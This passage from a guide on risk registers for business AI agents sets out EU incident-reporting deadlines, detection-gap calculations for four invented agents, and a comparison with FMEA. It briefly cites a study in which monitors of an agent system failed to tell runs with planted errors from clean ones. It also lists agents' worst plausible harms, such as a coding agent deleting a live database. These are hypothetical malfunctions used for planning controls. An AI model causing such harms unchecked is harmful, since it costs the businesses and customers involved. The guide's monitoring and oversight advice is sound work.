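| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | The provider or, where applicable, the deployer becoming aware of a serious incident | 15 days; 10 days after a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
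| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk AI systems | Identifying a serious incident | Immediately, to the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities |

These deadlines are maximums. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, a provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system is linked to the incident, or is reasonably likely to be. The 15-day limit applies even if the provider is still investigating. The GDPR also lets an organisation send what it knows first and add the rest later.

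NIS2 works through national laws, so a company has to check its own country's version. The GDPR's deadline may change, because the Commission proposed in November 2025 to extend it to 96 hours and require notification only when the risk to people is high. Financial firms may have to report some incidents under more than one law. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains that, under the draft, these firms would have to file an AI Act report as well only for incidents involving fundamental rights, such as discriminatory loan decisions.

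If the furniture maker's complaints agent leaks customers' door codes, the firm must notify the data protection authority. It must also tell the customers without undue delay if the leak puts them at high risk, which seems likely because strangers could open their doors. If the firm's invoice agent pays a fraudster instead of the timber merchant, probably none of these laws requires a report, even if the firm loses far more than €50,000. This assumes that the merchant is a company and that no personal data leaked.

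### Which AI Act duties apply now

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most duties for high-risk systems. The main dates are now as follows.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Original list of banned practices; AI literacy | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 |
| Most transparency duties, such as letting people know they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
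| Bans on systems that produce intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market before August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including deployers' monitoring | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* confirms the two dates in 2025. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, explains which transparency duties the Omnibus did not change.

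National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment and critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses in Annex III of the EU AI Act. An agent that screens job applicants would normally be high-risk, but one that pays invoices or drafts replies to complaints would not. From December 2027, the deployer of a high-risk agent must monitor it according to the provider's instructions and suspend it if it may present a serious enough risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

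Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers serious-incident reporting, has formally applied since 2 August 2026. The EU postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, but Article 73 is in a later chapter. However, it binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that define which systems are high-risk are in the postponed Section 1. Until those rules apply, it is hard to see whom Article 73 could bind in practice. A provider of hiring software might still want a lawyer's opinion before relying on this.

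The European Commission published *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) before the postponement. In *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026. A company can already use the draft template to see what information it would need.

The duty most likely to affect an ordinary company today is AI literacy. Since the Omnibus, companies have had to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level. One sensible measure would be to teach the clerk who reads the refund alerts how to recognize a failing agent.

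### A clock that starts at awareness

A reporting deadline that starts when a firm becomes aware of a leak doesn't by itself penalise slow detection. Suppose two firms leak the same customer data on 1 March. One discovers the leak on 1 September, after 184 days, and reports it two days later, which meets the GDPR's 72-hour deadline. The other discovers the leak within an hour but then takes 80 hours to report it, so it misses the deadline and must explain the delay.

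Starting the deadline when a company learns of a leak gives a careless company a small reason not to look, since it can't miss a deadline for a leak it never discovers. But lawmakers have a good reason for this rule, because a company can't report a leak it doesn't know about, and a deadline counted from the leak itself would often pass before the company could comply.

One could object that other duties fill the gap. Article 32 of the GDPR requires security appropriate to the risk, and the law's preamble calls for measures to establish immediately whether a breach has occurred. NIS2 requires organisations to handle incidents, which by its definition includes detecting them. DORA goes furthest, requiring financial firms to detect unusual activity promptly, set alert thresholds and automatically alert the staff responsible.

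Regulators use such duties. In 2020 the British data protection regulator fined British Airways £20 million over an attack that began in June 2018. The airline learned of the attack from a third party more than two months later and reported it within the deadline. The regulator still found the airline's security inadequate and criticised it for not detecting the attack itself.

Similarly, the US rule in Knight's case required reasonably designed controls but set no time limit for noticing problems. The SEC still found that inadequate controls had contributed to Knight's failure to detect the severity of the problem promptly. It also held that a procedure for monitoring the 97 emails could have prevented the losses. Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges, according to NYU's *Knight Capital Americas LLC*. That was less than 3% of its market losses.

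So the law can punish a company for noticing harm slowly, but less predictably than for reporting it late. A regulator can prove that a report was late with two timestamps, but to prove that monitoring was inadequate, it has to show what the company should have done, and it usually starts asking only after the harm has come to light. The furniture maker also can't tell from words such as "appropriate" and "promptly" whether to check for leaks every day or every month, so it still has to work that out from the harm itself.

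### What to add to the register

The register is the table in which a company records each agent's harms, times, controls and owner. It needs a few more entries for any harm that may trigger a legal duty. For the leaked door codes, those entries might look like this.

| Entry | Complaints agent |
|---|---|
| Law that applies | GDPR |
| Event that starts the clock | Someone at the firm is reasonably certain that customers' details have leaked |
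| Deadline and recipient | 72 hours to the data protection authority; customers without undue delay if the risk is high |
| Who decides and reports | Managing director, or the head of accounts if she is away |
| Records to keep | When the leak began, who noticed it and when, what the firm did, and why |

The last row matters even if the firm decides not to notify anyone, because the GDPR requires it to document every personal data breach.

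The 72 hours include weekends. If the customer service manager recognises the leak at 6 p.m. on Friday and tells nobody until 8 a.m. on Monday, only ten hours remain. An organisation under NIS2 would already have missed its early warning, due at 6 p.m. on Saturday. The person who reports therefore needs a deputy and a phone number that someone answers at weekends. Someone else should stop the agent meanwhile, so that paperwork doesn't delay the response.

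If a vendor runs the agent, the vendor may be the first to discover a leak. The GDPR requires a vendor that handles personal data for a customer to tell the customer about a leak "without undue delay", but the two could disagree about how long that allows. A contract can set a deadline in hours and name the person to call.

The legal deadline belongs in its own column, so that nobody mistakes it for the detection window. Similarly, the legal minimum for keeping records may be shorter than the business needs. From December 2027, deployers of high-risk systems in Annex III will generally have to keep their logs for at least six months, but the furniture maker's double payments could take 50 weeks to reach the tolerable loss, and by then six months of logs would not cover the first payments.

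A register with calculated windows and drill results would help a company show a regulator that it had taken detection seriously. It could also count against the company, because if an entry shows that a leak would be noticed months too late and nobody has acted on it for a year, the company can hardly claim that it didn't know. Each positive detection gap therefore needs a deadline for its owner to close it and the name of whoever accepts the risk until then.

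## A complete register for four agents, and how to judge one

An invented wholesaler that sells kitchen equipment to restaurants runs four AI agents. One pays invoices, one answers customers' questions, one changes the company's software and one writes sales emails. Each row of the register below describes one agent's largest plausible harm. All figures about this company are illustrative.

### The four rows

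| Agent | Worst plausible harm | Available time | Response time | Detection window | Detection time | Detection gap | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice | Acts on a forged email, changes a supplier's bank details and pays a fraudster | 4 h | 30 min | 3 h 30 min | Up to 31 days | About 31 days (740.5 h) | Delay the payment |
| Support | Shows one customer's data to another, affecting 2 people a day | 60 h | 4 h | 56 h | 9 days | 160 h | Check nightly and suspend automatically |
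| Coding | Deletes the live order database | 10 s | 5 min | −4 min 50 s | 2 min | 6 min 50 s | Remove the access |
| Sales | Promises a discount that doesn't exist, in 50 emails an hour | 2 h | 15 min | 1 h 45 min | 50 h | 48 h 15 min | Raise an alert for unknown discounts |

A full register would also name each agent's owner, give any legal deadline and include a second row for the harm most likely to go unnoticed.

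The payment program accepts nothing from the invoice agent after 1 p.m., and the bank releases payments at 5 p.m., so the company always has at least four hours to stop a payment. The supplier in this row gets €20,000 a week. The company can bear to lose €10,000 from one failure of this agent, so even one released payment exceeds that limit. The bookkeeper compares payments with suppliers' statements at the end of each month, which may be 31 days after the payment.

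The support agent sometimes opens the wrong customer's record and quotes from it. The company has decided it can tolerate this happening to five people, a limit the agent would reach in 60 hours at two people a day. The company expects to find out when a restaurant owner complains, after about nine days. By then the agent will have exposed about 18 people's data.

The coding agent can delete the order database in 10 seconds, and the latest backup may be a week old. An alarm alerts an engineer within two minutes that the website is down. Even with an instant alarm, the engineer would be 4 minutes and 50 seconds too late to stop the deletion, so no monitor could prevent it.

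The sales agent sends emails from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. on weekdays, so its row in the register counts only those hours. The sales manager reads the emails once a week, after 50 sending hours. A false discount could therefore go out in 2,500 emails before the manager sees it, although the company can bear only 100.

### Which row to deal with first

It is better to order the agents by the loss the company should expect if each harm happened and the staff noticed it as late as they do now than by the size of the gap. The gap measures how late the company would be, but not how much it would lose. Starting with the largest gap would put the coding agent last.

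| Rank | Agent | Loss by the time the harm stops | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Invoice | €100,000 | Five weekly payments of €20,000 |
| 2 | Coding | €60,000 | A week of orders to reconstruct and two days of lost sales |
| 3 | Sales | About €37,700 | 2,512 emails; one in 20 leads to an order, and the company honours the €300 discount |
| 4 | Support | About €9,000 | 18 people, at €500 each for apologies and compensation |

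The order doesn't depend on how likely each harm is. If the company had good records showing that one harm happens far more often than the others, it could reasonably move that row up. Most companies haven't run agents long enough to have such records.

The support agent's place at the bottom is also debatable, because the €500 covers only what the company pays. A customer whose data reaches a competitor may lose much more. One solution is to rank harms to outsiders in a separate list, so that a large loss to someone else isn't ranked low because it costs the company little.

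Converting the tolerable losses to money may show that the company has set them inconsistently. Here, the limits of 100 false emails and five exposed customers come to about €1,500 and €2,500, while the limit for the invoice agent is €10,000. The director may have good reasons to be stricter about broken promises than about lost money, but she should be able to explain them.

The company can make quick fixes out of priority order. For example, if a programmer can build the sales agent's alert in an afternoon, the company might as well do that first.

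### One change for each agent

The company now holds every payment to new bank details for two working days before sending it to the bank. Each working day, a clerk phones the suppliers concerned, using the numbers in the original contracts. This increases the available time to 52 hours and reduces the detection time to 24, counting only working days. If the clerk overlooks a supplier one day, the next day's call still comes in time.

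For the support agent, the company first considered a nightly program that compares the customer number in each reply with the recipient's and sends the staff a list of mismatches. On most weekdays, they would read about a mistake within 34 hours. But if the agent made one just after midnight on Friday morning, nobody would read the list until 10 a.m. on Monday, 82 hours later and past the 56-hour window. The company therefore lets the program suspend the agent as soon as it finds a mismatch. Checking each reply before it goes out would be better, but the software vendor provides the replies only once a night.

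The company takes away the coding agent's access to the live database. The harm listed for that agent is no longer plausible, so the owner has to enter the worst one that remains. Suppose the agent writes a faulty change to the pricing code, an engineer approves it, and the shop undercharges by €2 on each of 100 orders a day. The company can tolerate a loss of €5,000, so the available time is 25 days. Reversing the change and correcting the prices takes a day, which leaves a window of 24 days to notice the error. The company compares prices with its price list once a month, so it could notice a week too late. Comparing them weekly would close this gap.

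A cap wouldn't work for the sales agent because, with a weekly review, the company would have to limit the agent to about two emails an hour. Instead, a program searches outgoing emails for discounts that aren't on the price list and alerts whoever is on duty, who needs up to half an hour to recognise the problem. The company keeps the weekly review because the program would miss a false promise of free installation.

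| Agent | Available time | Response time | Detection window | Detection time | Detection gap | Loss by the time the harm stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice | 52 h | 30 min | 51 h 30 min | 24 h | −27 h 30 min | None |
| Support | 60 h | 1 min | Almost 60 h | 24 h | About −36 h | 2 people, €1,000 |
| Coding (undercharging) | 25 days | 1 day | 24 days | 7 days | −17 days | €1,600 |
| Sales | 2 h | 15 min | 1 h 45 min | 30 min | −1 h 15 min | 38 emails, about €560 |

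All the gaps are now negative, but the new detection times remain estimates until the company has held drills.

### Comparison with failure mode and effects analysis

Engineers rank failures by a different method, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). It dates from 1949, and Ford brought it to the car industry in the 1970s, as Barsalou recounts in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (2022). A team lists the ways a part or a step of the work could fail, with the causes and effects. It scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for how often the cause occurs, and for detection, where 10 means the existing checks would almost certainly miss it. Multiplying the three scores gives a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000. The team works on the failures with the highest numbers first.

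Suppose the wholesaler scores two failures this way.

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent deletes the order database | 9 | 2 | 5 | 90 |
| Support agent gets customers' names wrong | 3 | 6 | 5 | 90 |

The two failures tie, although one would cost €60,000 and the other would require only an apology. *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers* (Wheeler, 2011) explains why such results are meaningless. The scores are only rankings. A severity of 9 is worse than a 3 but not necessarily three times as bad, and multiplying the scores treats it as if it were. The 1,000 possible combinations of scores also produce only 120 distinct products, so unlike failures will often tie.

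Using real amounts would not necessarily put the deletion first either. If it happened once in ten years, it would cost an average of €6,000 a year, compared with €2,600 for wrong names that cost €50 in staff time every week. But if it happened only once in 30 years, the average would fall to €2,000, less than the wrong names. It still makes sense to look at severity first, because a company that can bear a €10,000 loss from one failure can bear a year of wrong names, while a single deletion would cost six times its limit.

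The car industry has come to a similar conclusion. AIAG's *Potential Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2008), the manual that Chrysler, Ford and General Motors used, already advised against relying mainly on the risk priority number or setting a threshold for it. In 2019 a joint American and German handbook replaced the number with an action priority of high, medium or low, according to a summary by the German car industry's quality centre (VDA QMC, *AIAG & VDA FMEA Handbook*, 2023). The team looks up the priority in a table that gives the most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. In the version that the software vendor Relyence reproduces in *FMEA AP (Action Priority)*, the deletion (9, 2, 5) is medium priority and the wrong names (3, 6, 5) are low.

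Barsalou compared the two methods on 10,000 randomly generated combinations of scores. A team that acted on every product of 100 or more would have skipped 249 combinations with a high action priority and worked on 625 with a low one. Real failures are not random, so a company's proportions would differ. The new method saves work only if the team acts on the high priorities alone, because there were about as many high and medium priorities combined as products of 100 or more.

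Wheeler proposes a simpler remedy, to sort failures by severity, break ties by occurrence, and break any remaining ties by detection. One of his readers objected that a failure scored 8, 1, 1 would then rank above one scored 7, 9, 9, though the second is almost as severe, far more frequent and much harder to detect. The objection seems right, and it applies to any ranking that considers one factor only to break ties in another. Ranking by expected loss avoids the problem because it uses amounts instead of scores.

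#### What the detection score leaves out

The detection score causes more trouble in rating agents than the multiplication does, because people can read it in two ways. When the coding agent deletes the database, the website goes down and everybody notices. Someone who takes "detection" to mean "would we notice?" gives it a 1, so the product is 18 and the action priority is low. Someone who asks whether any check would reveal the mistake before the data is gone gives it a 10, so the product is 180 and the priority is high. The register avoids this by recording when people would notice and how long the company has to act.

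ReliaSoft's *Supplemental FMEA for Monitoring and System Response (FMEA-MSR)* explains that the traditional score concerns faults a manufacturer can find before it releases a product. The 2019 handbook added a supplement for products already in use, and SAE International (2021), an engineering standards body, included it in its own standard. The supplement covers whether the system or its user detects a failure and what happens next, according to Quality Training Portal's *AIAG-VDA FMEA-MSRs*. This is much closer to a working agent's situation, although the supplement still produces a score.

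Car engineers do have a measure in units of time, the fault tolerant time interval. The international safety standard ISO 26262 defines it as the shortest time from a fault to a possible dangerous event. The car has to detect the fault and react within that interval, so the interval corresponds to the available time. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) points out that engineers usually record exactly when a fault occurs but rely on subjective judgement to decide when the danger begins. A company has the same difficulty when it sets a tolerable loss.

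*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) adapts FMEA to alerts from working agents. It replaces the detection score with exposure, meaning how widely a failure spreads and how long its effects last. It also ties each of four severity levels to a response. A catastrophic failure stops the automated work, a critical one needs human review before anyone relies on the result, a marginal one goes into periodic samples, and a negligible one needs no human involvement.

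They tried this on an agent system that checks invented accounting documents. Over 220 runs, it sent 243 findings to people and 10,210 less serious ones to automatic tracking. This greatly reduced what people had to review, but the monitors couldn't distinguish runs with deliberately planted errors from clean ones, because faults in how the system's parts fitted together masked the difference. A monitor can therefore produce a short list of alerts and still miss the harm listed in the register.

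In the 2019 FMEA handbook's table for manufacturing, human inspection can never earn a detection score better than 6, however careful the inspectors are (Quality Digest, 2020). Reviewers of a register can be equally sceptical of a detection time that depends on somebody paying attention.

### How to review a register

A reviewer can answer most of the questions below without knowing how the agents work.

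| Question | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| Does the register include every agent? | A list of credentials and of payments to model providers, to compare with the rows |
| Could this agent cause this harm? | The result of trying the action in a test copy with the agent's credential |
| Who set the tolerable loss, and when? | A dated decision from someone who would have to bear the loss |
| Where does the detection time come from? | Times from a drill or from the alert system, including one weekend |
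| Who can stop the agent on Sunday at 3 a.m.? | The rota, and proof that the old credential stopped working in a test |
| Does the control work today? | A demonstration in which it refuses or delays a harmless test action |
| Who has accepted a gap that is still open? | A name, a reason and a date by which the owner must close it |

The dates matter because anybody can make a row pass by raising the tolerable loss after the calculation. *agent-risk* (2026), a paper on assessing changes to agents, warns that a company could choose its definition of loss or its safety margin to favour approval, and recommends declaring the decision rule before reading the results. The reviewer can check that the tolerable loss was set before the first calculation and ask about any later increase.

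Each row should also record what the owner doesn't know. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for planning how to use agents, calls for each entry to cover the causes, the people or assets affected, the existing measures and the remaining uncertainty, and to name the decision-maker. It also says that a risk score shouldn't mechanically determine the outcome. The wholesaler's weakest number is probably the nine days until a customer complains, so that row should include where the figure came from.

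If the register is long, the reviewer can check a sample. Suppose a company's register has 80 rows covering 40 agents. If a quarter of the rows contain a wrong number, ten rows picked at random will include at least one wrong row about 95% of the time. If only one row in ten is wrong, the chance is about 67%. For each sampled row, the reviewer repeats the subtraction and traces one figure back to its source. The row with the largest expected loss deserves a check even if it isn't in the sample.

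#### Signs that someone filled it in for show

A register written to satisfy an auditor might describe the sales agent like this: "Harm: reputational damage. Detection: real-time monitoring. Gap: none. Owner: AI team." Nobody could use this row to decide anything, because it doesn't name an action, a time or a person.

Other signs appear only when the reviewer compares rows or versions:

- Every row has the same detection time, such as 24 hours, although the agents do different work.
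- No entry says "unknown".
- Several gaps are just below zero.
- The register has not changed for a year, although the agents have.
- No agent has ever lost a permission or had to wait for an approval because of it.

Each of these can have an innocent explanation. A firm with two simple agents may have no positive gaps. But if a company with 40 agents has never had to change anything, either it was remarkably careful from the start or nobody did the calculations.

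The reviewer shouldn't insist that similar agents have identical controls. Reid and colleagues decline to prescribe controls because the same failure can justify very different ones in two companies. A row copied from another firm, with that firm's tolerable loss and response time, is therefore worth questioning even if every number was correct there.

### When a row needs a fresh look

OpenAI advises companies to reassess an agent when it gains new tools, data access, autonomy or a new environment. A new model is also a reason to reassess. Each of the wholesaler's repaired rows can fail again after one of these changes.

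| Change | What happens to the row | New detection gap |
|---|---|---|
| New tool: the coding agent gets a connection to the hosting provider that can delete storage | The 10-second deletion becomes plausible again | 6 min 50 s |
| New data: customer records now include bank details, so the company can bear only one exposed person | Available time falls from 60 hours to 12 | About 12 h |
| New model: the sales agent writes 200 emails an hour instead of 50 | Available time falls from 2 hours to 30 minutes | 15 min |
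| More autonomy: urgent invoices skip the two-day hold | Available time falls from 52 hours to 4 | 20 h 30 min |

The change affecting the support agent is the easiest to miss, because nobody modified the agent itself. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) gives the similar example of an agent with access to an email inbox, which a company should reassess if people start using the inbox for more confidential information. Whoever adds the bank details to the customer records may not even know that an agent reads them.

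Changes around the agent can also invalidate a row. If the clerk who phones the suppliers leaves and nobody takes over, the detection time returns to 31 days. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), which applies FMEA to AI, lists weak control of changes and unclear rules about whom to alert among the conditions that affect whether anyone detects and contains a technical failure. A failed drill or an incident in a similar agent elsewhere is also a reason to redo the row. Khoo and colleagues expect a register of agent risks to need continual updating as the field develops.

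After an incident of its own, the company can ask three questions that Quality Digest describes from the car industry: why the problem happened, why the checks let it through, and why the planning did not anticipate it. The last answer may reveal a fault in other rows. If the owner of the sales agent never thought of false promises, the owner of the support agent may have overlooked them too.

Owners can't report changes that nobody tells them about, so it helps to have software check for them. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) proposes a structured record of each agent's owner, model version, tools and permissions. Software can compare the record with an earlier one and flag any change in autonomy, tools, memory, logging or approvals before the updated agent goes live. A small firm can get much of the benefit by adding the model version and settings to its monthly check of each agent's permissions.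 The guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also calls for logging changes to identities and privileges, TechInformed reports. A reviewer can search that log for changes made after the owner last updated the agent's row.

Some changes will still go unnoticed, such as a gradual rise in the number of emails the sales agent sends, so each row needs an expiry date, perhaps six months ahead for agents that can cause large losses. People tend to ignore reminders, so the company could make the agent's credential expire on the same day. If nobody has renewed the row by then, the agent stops working and somebody will ask why.
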